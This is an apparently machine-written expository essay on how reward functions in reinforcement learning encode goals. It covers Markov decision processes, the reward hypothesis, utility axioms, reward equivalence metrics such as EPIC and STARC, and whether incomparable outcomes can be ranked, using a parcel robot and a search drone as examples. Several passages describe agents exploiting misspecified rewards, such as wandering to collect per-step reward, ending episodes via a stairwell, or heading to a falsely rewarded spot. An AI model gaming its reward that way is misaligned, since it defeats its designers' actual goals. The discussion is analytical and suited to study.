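# Reward functions as encodings of goals: what is assumed when an objective is written as numbers on transitions

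## How reinforcement learning states a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer writes a rule that attaches a number to each thing that can happen, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour so that the numbers add up to a large total. The agent is given no other description of the goal, so the rule alone must express it. Describing the conditions under which it does so requires a small vocabulary, most of which the field took from the theory of optimal control. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines this vocabulary in its third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, and recent surveys such as Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keep nearly all of it.

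### The decision process

The basic model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, or situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. At each step, the agent takes an action a in its current state s and moves to a next state s' with probability P(s' | s, a). This probability depends only on s and a, not on earlier history, a condition called the Markov property. Sutton and Barto treat it as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that matters for the future. For example, if it will matter later whether a vase is still standing, the state has to record that.

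One step of interaction, written (s, a, s'), is a transition. The reward function R(s, a, s') gives each transition one real number, positive or negative. Some writers use a shorter form, R(s, a), which is the average over the possible next states:

R(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) · R(s, a, s'), summed over s'

Sutton and Barto treat the reward as part of the agent's environment, even when a computer inside a robot's body calculates it. They argue that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will.

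The return is the sum of the rewards along one course of events:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 all rewards count equally. According to Murphy, the discount factor keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction may go on forever (provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded), and it favours finishing tasks early. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. If the interaction is sure to end, the designer can set γ to 1 and add the rewards without discounting.

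A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The policy and the environment together determine the probability of every course of events, and therefore the average return, which is called the expected return and written E[G | π]. The policy ordering ranks all policies by their expected return from the starting state, and a policy at the top is optimal.

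### A robot, a parcel and a vase

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel to a door. The designer pays +10 for the delivery, charges 1 for every step, and charges v if the robot breaks a vase. The short route takes 3 steps and passes the vase, which the robot knocks over with a probability of 10%. The long route takes 7 steps and is safe. The parcel arrives in any case, and there is no discounting. With v = 20, and with the vase standing beside the second step of the short route, the possible courses of events look like this:

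| Route | Vase | Probability | Rewards in order | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | stands | 0.9 | −1, −1, +9 | 7 |
| Short | breaks | 0.1 | −1, −21, +9 | −13 |
| Long | stands | 1 | −1 six times, then +9 | 3 |

The short route has an expected return of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−13) = 5, and the long route has 3, so the short route is the better policy under this reward function. A robot that tosses a fair coin at the fork has an expected return of 4. A robot that never leaves the starting point ranks lowest because it loses 1 per step forever.

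We include s' in the reward because of the second step of the short route. The state and action are the same whether or not the vase falls, but the reward is −21 if it falls and −1 if it doesn't. The average, R(s, a), is −3, which is enough for computing expected returns.

Without the penalty per step, or something like it, speed would not be part of the goal. Sutton and Barto set an exercise on this in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A designer gives a robot a reward of +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and then finds that the robot is not getting any better at escaping. Every run that eventually gets out has a return of 1, however long it took, so the rewards do not favour a faster escape. Sutton and Barto's usual remedy is a reward of −1 for each step before the exit. Discounting also favours speed. At γ = 0.9, the parcel robot's two routes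 have returns of about 3.6 and 0.1, so the gap between them grows from 2 to 3.5 although the individual rewards are unchanged.

Designers have fitted many tasks into this form. For a robot learning to walk, researchers have made the reward proportional to its forward motion. For chess, Sutton and Barto suggest +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. Their can-collecting robot receives +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. A maze in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives +100 for reaching the goal and −10 for hitting an obstacle. Sutton and Barto warn that the reward should convey what the designer wants done, not how to do it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and still lose the game.

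### The reward hypothesis

These examples rest on a general claim, the reward hypothesis. According to the textbook, any goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single received number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) credits the claim to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who put it forward in 2004, and cites the textbook and a 2017 lecture by Michael Littman as places where it appears. The paper also explains why it matters whether the hypothesis is true. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If McCarthy was right about intelligence and Sutton is right about goals, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. Sutton's hypothesis concerns only what a goal is, whereas the later "reward is enough"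 hypothesis holds that maximising reward accounts for intelligence and its associated abilities.

The hypothesis is informal, and most of the difficulty is in interpreting the words "well thought of". Bowling and colleagues propose a demanding reading. For any preference a person might have between ways of behaving, there must be a reward function and a discount rule under which one policy has at least as high an expected discounted sum of rewards as another exactly when the person likes it at least as well. A designer who only wants the parcel delivered properly might be content with a much weaker condition.

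### What it means for a reward to express a goal

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to do a task. Alice must first decide what the task is, then find a signal that conveys it to Bob. They suggest that reward solves only the second problem, and that how well it does so depends on what Alice means by a task.

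In a weak sense, a task is a single desired policy, and a reward function expresses the task if that policy has the highest return. Such a reward function always exists when the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The reward can be 0 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. The desired policy then has a return of 0, the highest possible, and any policy that departs from it in a state the agent might reach has a lower return.

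A more obvious recipe is +1 for the right action and −1 for a wrong one. This works if every run has the same length, but it can fail if the agent's choices affect how long a run lasts. Suppose we want the parcel robot to take the short route, where three right actions earn it +3. A robot that turns off onto the long route loses 1 for the wrong turn, but from then on the right action is to keep walking to the door, which takes six more steps at +1 each. It finishes with +5, so the unwanted policy earns a higher total than the wanted one.

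Even the safe recipe allows ties between policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches. Abel and colleagues describe an environment with two states, the second unreachable, in which no reward function can favour one action over another in the second state. They list this among the tasks that reward cannot express. Bowling and colleagues, who start from preferences about what happens, reply in effect that there was nothing to express, because the two policies produce the same courses of events with the same probabilities, so a goal about outcomes has to treat them as equally good. This reply seems right for practical purposes, and the weak claim stands if these harmless ties are allowed.

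The strong understanding requires the whole ordering of policies to be correct, including the order among policies that nobody would choose. Abel and colleagues motivate it with a small textbook grid that contains a goal square and a square on fire. The instruction to reach the goal as fast as possible identifies the best behaviour. But it does not rank an agent that walks straight into the fire against one that idles at the start, although Alice surely prefers one to the other.

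The safe recipe shows how much the two understandings can differ. If we apply it to the parcel robot, again with the short route as the wanted policy, the cautious long route has a return of −1 because it involves one wrong action, at the fork. A robot that walks up to the vase, pushes it over on purpose, and then delivers the parcel has also taken one wrong action, so its return is also −1. Under the original reward function, with v = 20, the long route has a return of 3 and deliberately breaking the vase has a return of −14.

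Two reward functions can also agree on the best policy but rank other policies differently, even when neither function is contrived. Sutton and Barto describe two ways to reward an agent for balancing a pole on a cart. One gives a reward of +1 for each step on which the pole stays up, without discounting. The other gives −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise, with discounting. Under both, the return is highest for an agent that keeps the pole up as long as possible. Suppose, however, that one agent always drops the pole at the tenth step, while another drops it at either the first or the twenty-first step with equal probability. Their expected returns are 9 and 10 under the first scheme. Under the second, with each attempt treated separately and γ = 0.9, they are about −0.39 and −0.56, which reverses the ranking.

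How a reward function ranks policies below the best one matters because agents seldom reach the best one. Sutton and Barto say that in problems of any interest an agent can only approximate an optimal policy. Training therefore stops at an imperfect policy, and which one it stops at depends on which imperfect policies have higher returns.

### From preferences to numbers

Decision theory, which predates reinforcement learning, provides most of the answer to when a reward function exists that gets the whole ordering right. Suppose the designer of the parcel robot can rank the three outcomes: quick delivery with the vase intact is best, slow delivery comes second, and quick delivery with a broken vase is worst. This ranking doesn't determine which route the robot should take, because the long route yields the middle outcome for certain, while the short route is a gamble between the best and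 the worst. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, draw the standard conclusion that one has to begin with preferences between gambles. Every policy in a given environment amounts to a gamble over courses of events, so a designer who can rank the gambles can also rank the policies.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which rankings of gambles one can reproduce by assigning numbers to outcomes and averaging them. They stated the conditions as four axioms, in which an "option" is any gamble, including one whose outcome is certain.

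- Completeness: of any two options, one is at least as good as the other (both may hold, and then they are equally good).
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, leaves their ranking unchanged.

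By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a ranking satisfies these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that assigns a real number to every outcome such that one option is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function u is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that any other function that represents the ranking in this way has the form a·u + b, with a greater than zero.

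The proof constructs utilities from the designer's choices, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh go through the construction for four abstract outcomes. For the robot, the best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. The designer then gives the probability p at which a slow but certain delivery is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists. If the designer answers 0.8, the long route has a utility of 0.8. The short route is the same kind of gamble with p = 0.9, so its utility is 0.9 and the designer prefers it. The uniqueness clause permits multiplying every utility by 20 and subtracting 13. The three outcomes then get 7, 3 and −13, the returns in the table above, while the short route gets 5 and the long route 3. Setting v = 20 therefore expresses the same preference as answering 0.8.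 A designer who answered 0.95 would prefer the long route and would have to set v to 80.

A utility has no meaning in isolation. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the symbols of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing until one connects it to preferences between ways of acting, and two reward functions with quite different numbers can mean the same thing.

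This theorem assigns numbers to whole courses of events, while R assigns them to single transitions. Bowling and colleagues observe that one can always define the reward for a step as the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start, and R can depend only on s, a and s'. For rewards on single transitions, the designer's preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal indifference. This axiom makes the value of a history a sum, possibly discounted, of the rewards on its transitions.

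The designer also has less freedom to relabel at this point. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number still preserves the ranking of courses of events, but adding the same number to each reward can change it, because courses of events differ in length. If the parcel robot's designer adds 1 to the reward for every step, the short route gains 3 and the long route gains 7, so the long route now has the higher total, 10 to 8.

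## What a number on a transition commits the designer to

The designer of the parcel robot has to choose a penalty v for breaking the vase, and that choice also determines how a broken vase compares with extra steps and missed deliveries. The short route has an expected return of 7 − 0.1v and the long route has 3, so the two are equal at v = 40. The robot should risk the vase to save four steps when v is below 40, and take the long route when v is above 40. A designer who sets v = 20 may be thinking only about vases, but has also decided that breaking one is as bad as walking 20 extra steps or losing the reward for two deliveries.

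### A table of exchange rates

Each step has a reward of −1 and a breakage has a reward of −v, so a detour of d extra steps that removes a breakage risk of p is worth taking when p × v is greater than d. With v = 20, the robot should accept a risk of up to 20% to save four steps. With v = 80, the more cautious designer's choice, it should accept only up to 5%. Any two such numbers in a reward function imply an exchange rate, which is how much of one good or harm the function treats as equal to a given amount of another. A designer who assigns numbers to ten kinds of event fixes 45 exchange rates, most of them probably without noticing.

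Some of these rates are easy to defend. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, observe that reward functions work best when all outcomes have a common unit, such as time, money or energy. But it is hard to say how many dollars a scuffed wall or a dropped clean fork is worth. Designers who pick such penalties informally may have to retrain the agent with several sets of numbers. A break-even calculation takes less work and turns the penalty into a question that a person can answer, such as whether it is acceptable to break a vase on one trip in ten to save four steps on every trip. Choosing any v below 40 amounts to answering yes. A larger v lowers the break-even risk, but every finite penalty has one (an infinite penalty raises problems of its own). At v = 4,000, the break-even risk is one in a thousand.

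The parcel robot's reward function omits the scuffed wall, which commits the designer to giving it a value of zero. If the robot can save one step by scraping along the wall, it should do so on every trip, because its return rises by 1 and nothing is subtracted for the scuff. An omitted event can still lower the return through its consequences, as when the robot drops the parcel and needs two steps to pick it up, but a scuffed wall has no such consequences for the robot. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell about reward functions that cover only some of the features that matter. Under certain assumptions, optimising such a function can lead to outcomes that are arbitrarily bad when all the features are counted.

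### Charging for a state, an action or a transition

Many reward functions attach numbers to states alone, in the form R(s). For the vase, this would mean subtracting 20 on every step that ends with the vase in pieces. On the short route the vase breaks at the second step and is still in pieces at the third, so the penalty totals 40. The expected return of the short route falls from 5 to 3, and the two routes tie. If the door were ten steps further on, the same accident would add another 200 to the penalty. The total penalty on a state therefore grows with how long the state lasts. That suits a fire or a blocked corridor, which do more harm the longer they last. For a single breakage, the designer can put the penalty on the transition from an intact vase to a broken one, so that it applies only once.

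Littman and colleagues built a small environment in which penalising the bad states, by any amount, fails to produce the right behaviour. The agent chooses once between two actions. The first takes it through a bad state, such as a collision, for one step and then to the goal. With the second, the agent has probability 1 − p of reaching the goal without entering a bad state, and probability p of entering another bad state and staying there forever. The designer wants the agent to maximise its chance of reaching the goal without ever being in a bad state, so the second action is better for every p below 1.

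Suppose the goal is worth +1, each step in a bad state is worth −r, and γ = 0.8. Passing through a bad state then incurs a penalty of r, while staying in one forever incurs r × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5r. At p = 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.5r for the second action and r for the first, so any r above 0.16 makes up for the second action's lower chance of reaching the goal. At p = 0.3, the second action's expected penalty rises to 1.5r. The designer still wants the agent to choose it, but raising r now makes it less attractive relative to the first. Only a negative penalty, which would reward the agent for collisions, could reverse the choice. Littman and colleagues explain that the designer wants to distinguish zero visits from one or more, but an expected discounted sum counts the visits.

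A one-time penalty on the transition into a bad state solves this particular case. If the penalty is r, the expected penalties for the two actions are r and pr, and the second action has the higher return whenever r is greater than 0.8p/(1 − p). This threshold is about 0.09 at p = 0.1, 0.34 at p = 0.3 and 7.2 at p = 0.9, so the designer can find a suitable r for any given slip risk, but no single r works for all of them. Littman and colleagues propose adding a memory to the state that records whether the agent has already been in a bad state, and treating the first visit as failure of the whole task. The difficulty extends beyond their example. Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks can be expressed by a reward function in each of several environments separately, but not by any single reward function in all of them at once.

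A reward written as R(s, a) averages over outcomes, so it can become wrong when the environment changes. The average for the second step of the short route, −3, is correct only while the breakage risk is 10%. If somebody moves the vase closer to the path and the risk rises to 50%, rewards on triples give the step an average of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−21) = −11. The short route is then worth −3, and the robot should switch to the long one. A robot that uses the old average still values the short route at 5, so it keeps taking that route and breaks the vase on about half its trips.

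| Where the designer puts the penalty of 20 | Short route at 10% risk | Short route at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| On the transition, R(s, a, s') | 5 | −3 |
| On the state and action, R(s, a), averaged at 10% risk | 5 | 5 |
| On each step that ends with a broken vase, R(s) | 3 | −13 |

The long route is worth 3 throughout.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied this freedom in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They define an S'-redistribution as any change to the rewards that preserves the average reward over next states for each state and action. Replacing −1 and −21 with −3 and −3 is one example. Another is replacing them with −4 if the vase stands and +6 if it breaks, because 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 6 is also −3. When the risk of breakage is 10%, a robot that receives 6 points for breaking the vase ranks all policies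 exactly as the original robot does. When the risk is 50%, the short route is worth 9 to the robot with the new rewards.

They prove that this can happen wherever the probabilities change. If the outcomes of an action in some state have different probabilities in two environments, a redistribution that is harmless in the first can give that action any average reward in the second. The proof needs only that the probabilities differ, because the old average and the new one then give two independent linear equations, which always have a solution. This matters most when an algorithm infers the reward function from an expert's behaviour in one environment, such as a simulator. Even unlimited data of that kind cannot distinguish the reward function that penalises breakage from the one that rewards it, and the real building may have slightly different probabilities.

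The theorem requires that rewards can vary with s'. If they can depend only on s and a, redistribution is impossible, but then the designer has assumed that the outcome of an action makes no difference to its worth. Skalse and colleagues think the choice of form usually matters little when a designer writes the rewards by hand, because adding states can have the same effect as letting rewards depend on s'. For example, the parcel robot could be penalized in a state "the vase has just broken" that lasts for one step.

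### Scale and zero point

Multiplying rewards by a positive number preserves the goal only if every reward is multiplied by the same number. Suppose one team writes the delivery rewards, another writes the damage penalties, and the robot receives the sum. If the second team doubles its penalties, their relative sizes stay the same, but the robot will now take up to 40 extra steps to avoid breaking a vase, instead of 20.

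Scale also matters to methods that do not simply maximise the expected return. Some models of behaviour assume that an agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value, so it picks better actions more often. With the original rewards, a robot that behaves this way compares 5 with 3 at the fork and takes the short route about 88% of the time. Dividing all the rewards by ten shrinks the gap from 2 to 0.2 and lowers the figure to 55%. Skalse and colleagues proved that the scale of the rewards can be inferred from policies of this kind, and from policies trained with a bonus for randomness, but not from an optimal policy.

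Adding a constant to every reward preserves the ranking of policies under narrower conditions. In a discounted task that never ends, adding c to every transition adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, which is 200 for c = 2 and γ = 0.99, so the ranking does not change. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a more general condition, under which the set of optimal policies stays the same if all possible trajectories from each state have the same length.

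The parcel robot's task doesn't meet this condition. If the designer adds 2 to the reward for every step, each step before delivery earns +1. The short route is now worth 11 and the long route 17, but the robot can do better than either by wandering about, because it keeps earning 1 per step until it delivers. Discounting does not prevent this. At γ = 0.99, the long route is worth about 16 and never delivering is worth 100, so the robot does best by avoiding the door.

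A negative reward per step can go wrong in the other direction. Suppose a parcel robot starts 15 steps from the door, so even a perfect delivery has a return of −5. If it can end the episode in one step by driving down a stairwell, and the designer has set no extra penalty for that, the stairwell is the better choice, with a return of −1. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes the same problem in simulated control tasks, where programmers often stop a run as soon as the agent leaves some desired region, because this speeds up learning. When the rewards were negative, learning could drive a simulated pendulum out of the region, because ending the run stopped the negative rewards. Designers usually counter this with a penalty for termination or an "alive bonus", a positive reward for each step on which the run continues.

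The zero point matters in these cases because a finished episode earns nothing more. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests writing this out by treating the end as a final state in which the agent stays forever and receives 0 at each step. The task is then endless, and with discounting, adding a constant to all transitions, including those in the final state, is harmless again. The designer of the wandering robot raised the reward for walking but left the reward for being finished at 0. So in a task that can end, the sign of a reward has a meaning it lacks in an endless one, since a step at −1 is worse than being finished and a step at +1 is better.

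### When two reward functions are equivalent

In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if positive scaling, S'-redistribution and potential shaping can turn one into the other. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some function Φ that gives each state a number. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves this for finite environments with discounting. It first shows that two reward functions give the same ordering exactly when their expected returns are related by J₁ = a·J₂ + b, with a greater than zero, which is the same freedom that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows for utilities. Scaling accounts for a and shaping for b, while redistribution does not change expected returns. In an endless discounted task, adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping, with the same Φ for every state.

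Most pairs of reward functions are not equivalent, so it would be useful to know how much they differ. Comparing their tables entry by entry is a poor guide. Multiplying a function by 1,000 puts it far from the original without changing the goal. If all the rewards are tiny, flipping their signs barely changes the numbers but reverses the ordering.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) proposes a distance called EPIC that is unaffected by scaling and shaping. EPIC removes shaping by correcting each reward for the average reward available from the state before and from the state after. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two corrected functions over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so 0 means equivalent and 1 means opposite. In one example, two reward functions for a three-by-three grid have the same best policy if the agent always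 moves where it intends to, but different best policies if the floor is slippery. Under one of them, a fall into a "cliff" carries a penalty of 4, and the best policy on the slippery floor accepts a penalty of 1 to walk along a safer row. The EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.27, and computing it doesn't require training an agent on either. Somebody who watched trained agents on the dry floor could conclude that the two functions were the same.

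The measured distance between two reward functions depends on which transitions are sampled. Gleave and colleagues made a reward function called Mirage for a maze task. It is identical to the true one except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. Its distance from the true function was 0.00005 when measured on the movements of an expert, who never goes there, but about 0.4 on a mixture of expert and random movements. Agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, against −5.2 for agents trained on the true rewards. An error in one rarely visited area was enough to cause this, because an optimising agent goes wherever the reward is high. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing reward functions from a sparse sample of transitions.

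The STARC distances of Skalse, Motwani and colleagues ignore differences due to redistribution as well as shaping and scale, so the distance is zero exactly when two reward functions order policies the same way in the given environment. They also proved that, in a fixed finite environment, a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Regret here is the true return lost by switching to a policy that the other reward function ranks at least as high, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random 32-state environments, one version of STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with the regret of optimal policies, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In a continuous robot-arm task, their estimates correctly ordered several reward functions by distance from the true one, but the values were far off, with an estimate of about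 0.9 for a pair whose real distance is 0.

In the parcel robot's house, with a breakage risk of 10%, STARC correctly puts the triple and the stored average at distance zero, because every policy has the same expected return under both. EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it separates the two as long as the sample includes both outcomes of the risky step. A designer who is sure of the environment will prefer STARC's result, but EPIC's is more useful if somebody may move the vase.

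### Rewards as syntax

Abel and Ho generalize this research by comparing rewards to the symbols of a language. Syntax is the form of expressions and the rules for combining them, and semantics is what they mean. "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" and "The neighbor's cat was chased by Rex" differ in syntax but describe the same event. Abel and Ho propose to treat goals in the same way. Rewards are the elementary symbols, and they combine into the value of a policy through a discounted sum over time and an expectation over possibilities. On this view, values are still syntax, and their meaning is the preference over policies that they represent. Potential shaping, like turning an active sentence into a passive one, changes the form but keeps the meaning.

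A table of rewards therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the rules for combining them. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) define a Markov-reward objective as a pair, the reward function and the discount factor. The exchange rates depend on both. Without discounting, the parcel robot's routes tie at v = 40. At γ = 0.9 they tie at about v = 59, because discounting shrinks the reward at the end of the long route more. A designer who chose v = 50 to protect the vase, then added this discounting to make training easier, would send the robot back to the short route.

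Abel and Ho point out that expressions with the same meaning can differ in usefulness. They give the example of a person who wants to eat out less. Cooking at home more is nearly the same goal, but it is easier to plan for because one can start from a single dish instead of a long list of restaurants to avoid. Reward functions on single transitions have a similar advantage over many other ways of stating goals, because efficient planning algorithms exist for them. Abel and Ho suggest that the field may add up rewards as it does more because of this convenience than because of any argument about what goals are.

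They are less consistent about when two reward functions mean the same thing. In most of the paper, the two must give the same preferences over policies, but in the discussion of shaping they need only give the same optimal behaviour, which is a much looser standard. By that standard, the recipe that gives 0 for a prescribed action and −1 for any other would mean the same as the original parcel rewards, even though it gives deliberate vandalism the same penalty as a cautious detour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, adopt the stricter standard because training usually ends at an imperfect policy.

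Even the stricter standard depends on the environment. The reward function that gives 6 for a broken vase has the same meaning as the original in a house where the risk is 10%, but a different meaning where it is 50%. Subramani and colleagues therefore define a way of specifying objectives as a function from environments to policy orderings. By that definition, a designer who writes −21 on a transition is also ranking policies for houses the robot has never entered.

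## Whether all outcomes can be ranked

Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. A reward function therefore ranks any two courses of events, and any two gambles between them, even if the designer has no view about them. If the completeness axiom holds, the designer already has a ranking for every pair, and the reward function only records it.

The parcel robot's outcomes are fairly easy to rank. For a harder case, suppose a designer has to score two outcomes for a drone that searches for missing people. In one, the drone reads the phone locations of 200 people who live nearby, without their consent, and finds the missing person at once. In the other, it doesn't read the phones, and the person spends 30 more minutes cold and in pain before being rescued, but has no lasting injury. The designer thinks about it for a long time and can't say which is worse.

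### Four things this might mean

Completeness allows the designer to be indifferent, which means thinking the two outcomes equally bad. Bowling and colleagues give the example of someone who would be just as satisfied with an apple as with a banana, and they distinguish indifference from having no preference at all.

Or the designer may not know enough to rank the outcomes. Whether one is worse may depend on who will see the location data, in which case more information would settle the question.

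A third possibility is that the outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, credits the best-known version of this account to the philosopher Joseph Raz. On Raz's account, it is false that one outcome is better than, worse than, or as good as the other, so more information would not help to rank them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh instead call such pairs "incommensurable" and keep "incomparable" for a narrower class.

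*Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang 2013) starts from the literal meaning of incommensurable, which is lacking a common measure. Somebody may be sure that oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal but unable to say how much better. This alone does not prevent anyone from writing a reward function, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction derives its unit from rankings of gambles. A problem arises when a designer can rank the outcomes but not all the gambles. The parcel robot's first designer judged a slow delivery exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the best outcome. Another designer might say only that this chance should be somewhere between 0.8 and 0.95. That designer has ranked all three outcomes but cannot rank a slow delivery against the short route, which is the same kind of gamble with a 0.9 chance of the best outcome.

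### The small-improvement argument

How could anyone tell that two outcomes are incomparable and not simply equal? Raz compared a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but a slightly improved legal career doesn't seem better than the musical one either, as it would have to be if the two had been equal. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument and sets out its premises. For the drone, they are:

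1. The 30-minute delay is neither better nor worse than the privacy breach.
2. A 29-minute delay is better than a 30-minute delay.
3. The 29-minute delay is not better than the privacy breach.
4. Therefore, the 30-minute delay and the breach are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. Nobody is likely to dispute that a shorter delay is better, so the argument depends on the two judgements about the breach. An opponent can reply that those judgements only reflect ignorance, and that one outcome is worse although the designer can't tell which.

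Chang answers with a case where ignorance is an implausible explanation. Suppose you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. You know everything relevant, and you are the authority on what tastes better to you. This shows at most that some pairs are incomparable. A designer also has no such authority on whether privacy or rescue is better.

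Chang therefore also gives a version that does not rely on a verdict about any particular pair. Adapted to the drone, it starts with every possible delay from one minute to a whole day. The shortest delays are better than the breach and the longest are worse. Suppose that, for harms so different in kind, one extra minute cannot change a delay from better than the breach to worse. Then some delay in between must be neither better nor worse. If that delay were exactly as bad as the breach, a delay 30 seconds shorter would be better than the breach and one 30 seconds longer would be worse. These two delays are a minute apart, which contradicts the assumption.

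Chang argues that such pairs can still be compared, through a fourth relation, "on a par", which holds between Mozart and Michelangelo in creativity. If she is right, the designer can compare the breach with the delay but still cannot write the result as two numbers, since one number can only be greater than, smaller than or equal to another.

### Is the ranking missing or only vague?

The assumption that one minute never matters resembles the old puzzle in which one hair never makes the difference between bald and not bald. This suggests that the ranking of breach and delay is vague. Just as some people are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, a 30-minute delay may be neither definitely better than the breach nor definitely not better. The first premise of the small-improvement argument would then not be true. Chang has since agreed that the argument alone does not rule out vagueness,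 although she thinks other arguments do.

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, uses what he calls the collapsing principle to argue for the vague reading. Under this principle, x is better than y if it is false that y is better than x but not false that x is better than y. His example is a government that names each new suburb after the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have one. Suppose the claim that Wye is the greater of two candidates, Exe and Wye, is false, while the opposite claim is not false. The government should then obviously name the suburb after Exe.

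If all delays between roughly 10 and 60 minutes were truly incomparable with the breach, the lower edge of this range would presumably be blurred. For a delay on that blurred edge, it is false that the breach is better, but not false that the delay is better. The collapsing principle then implies that the delay is better, which contradicts its being on the blurred edge. Incomparability would therefore need perfectly sharp edges, which is hard to believe.

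Luke Elson gave a counterexample to the principle, in which large countries are better for holidays and size doesn't otherwise matter. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so the principle makes France definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. But China is definitely large, so the principle also makes China definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely not large. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), Broome accepts that this refutes the principle as a universal truth, but he still defends the vague reading on other grounds. Elson also defends that reading without using the principle, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

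The drone's designer doesn't need to wait for this dispute to be settled, because writing down a number is a decision on either view. No further research into the designer's own values would have revealed that number. If "better" is vague, there are many equally acceptable ways to make it precise, which Broome calls sharpenings. Each gives a complete ranking and an exact delay that is as bad as the breach, but no sharpening is the single correct one. If the outcomes are incomparable, no delay is exactly as bad as the breach.

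### How numbers fill the gap

Suppose the designer gives the drone a reward of −1 for each minute of delay and has no view on whether the breach is better or worse than a delay of between 10 and 60 minutes. The designer might try to express this by giving the breach a reward of −30, the same as a 30-minute delay.

This makes the drone indifferent between a breach and a 30-minute delay, which is not what the designer meant. The drone will read the phones to avoid a 31-minute delay but not a 29-minute one. The penalty also determines which risks of a breach the drone accepts. With a penalty of 30, it accepts a 10% risk to save more than 3 minutes, and a 1% risk to save more than 18 seconds. A penalty of 40 would rank the breach below the 30-minute delay, and the drone would then accept a 10% risk only to save more than 4 minutes. Across the range the designer could not judge, from 10 to 60,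 the saving required for a 10% risk varies from 1 minute to 6.

Treating two outcomes as exactly tied is therefore no more neutral than ranking one above the other. The tie directly affects a choice only in the rare case where two returns are equal, but it also determines how gains of one kind are weighed against losses of another in every other comparison.

### Can an agent with gaps be led into a sure loss?

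The usual argument for filling gaps in a ranking is that an agent that leaves them open can end up worse off for certain. Suppose the drone may take any plan as long as no available plan is better. This rule, which the economist Amartya Sen calls maximization, lets an agent choose between plans it cannot rank. The drone is carrying out a rescue with a 29-minute delay. It switches to the phone search, which is not worse. Before reading any phones it switches back, which is not worse either, but switching has used up a minute, so the delay is now 30 minutes. Ten such rounds would make it 39. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version with careers, in which someone moves from music to law, then to a slightly worse career in music, and then pays to get the original one back. She ends up where she started, with less money.

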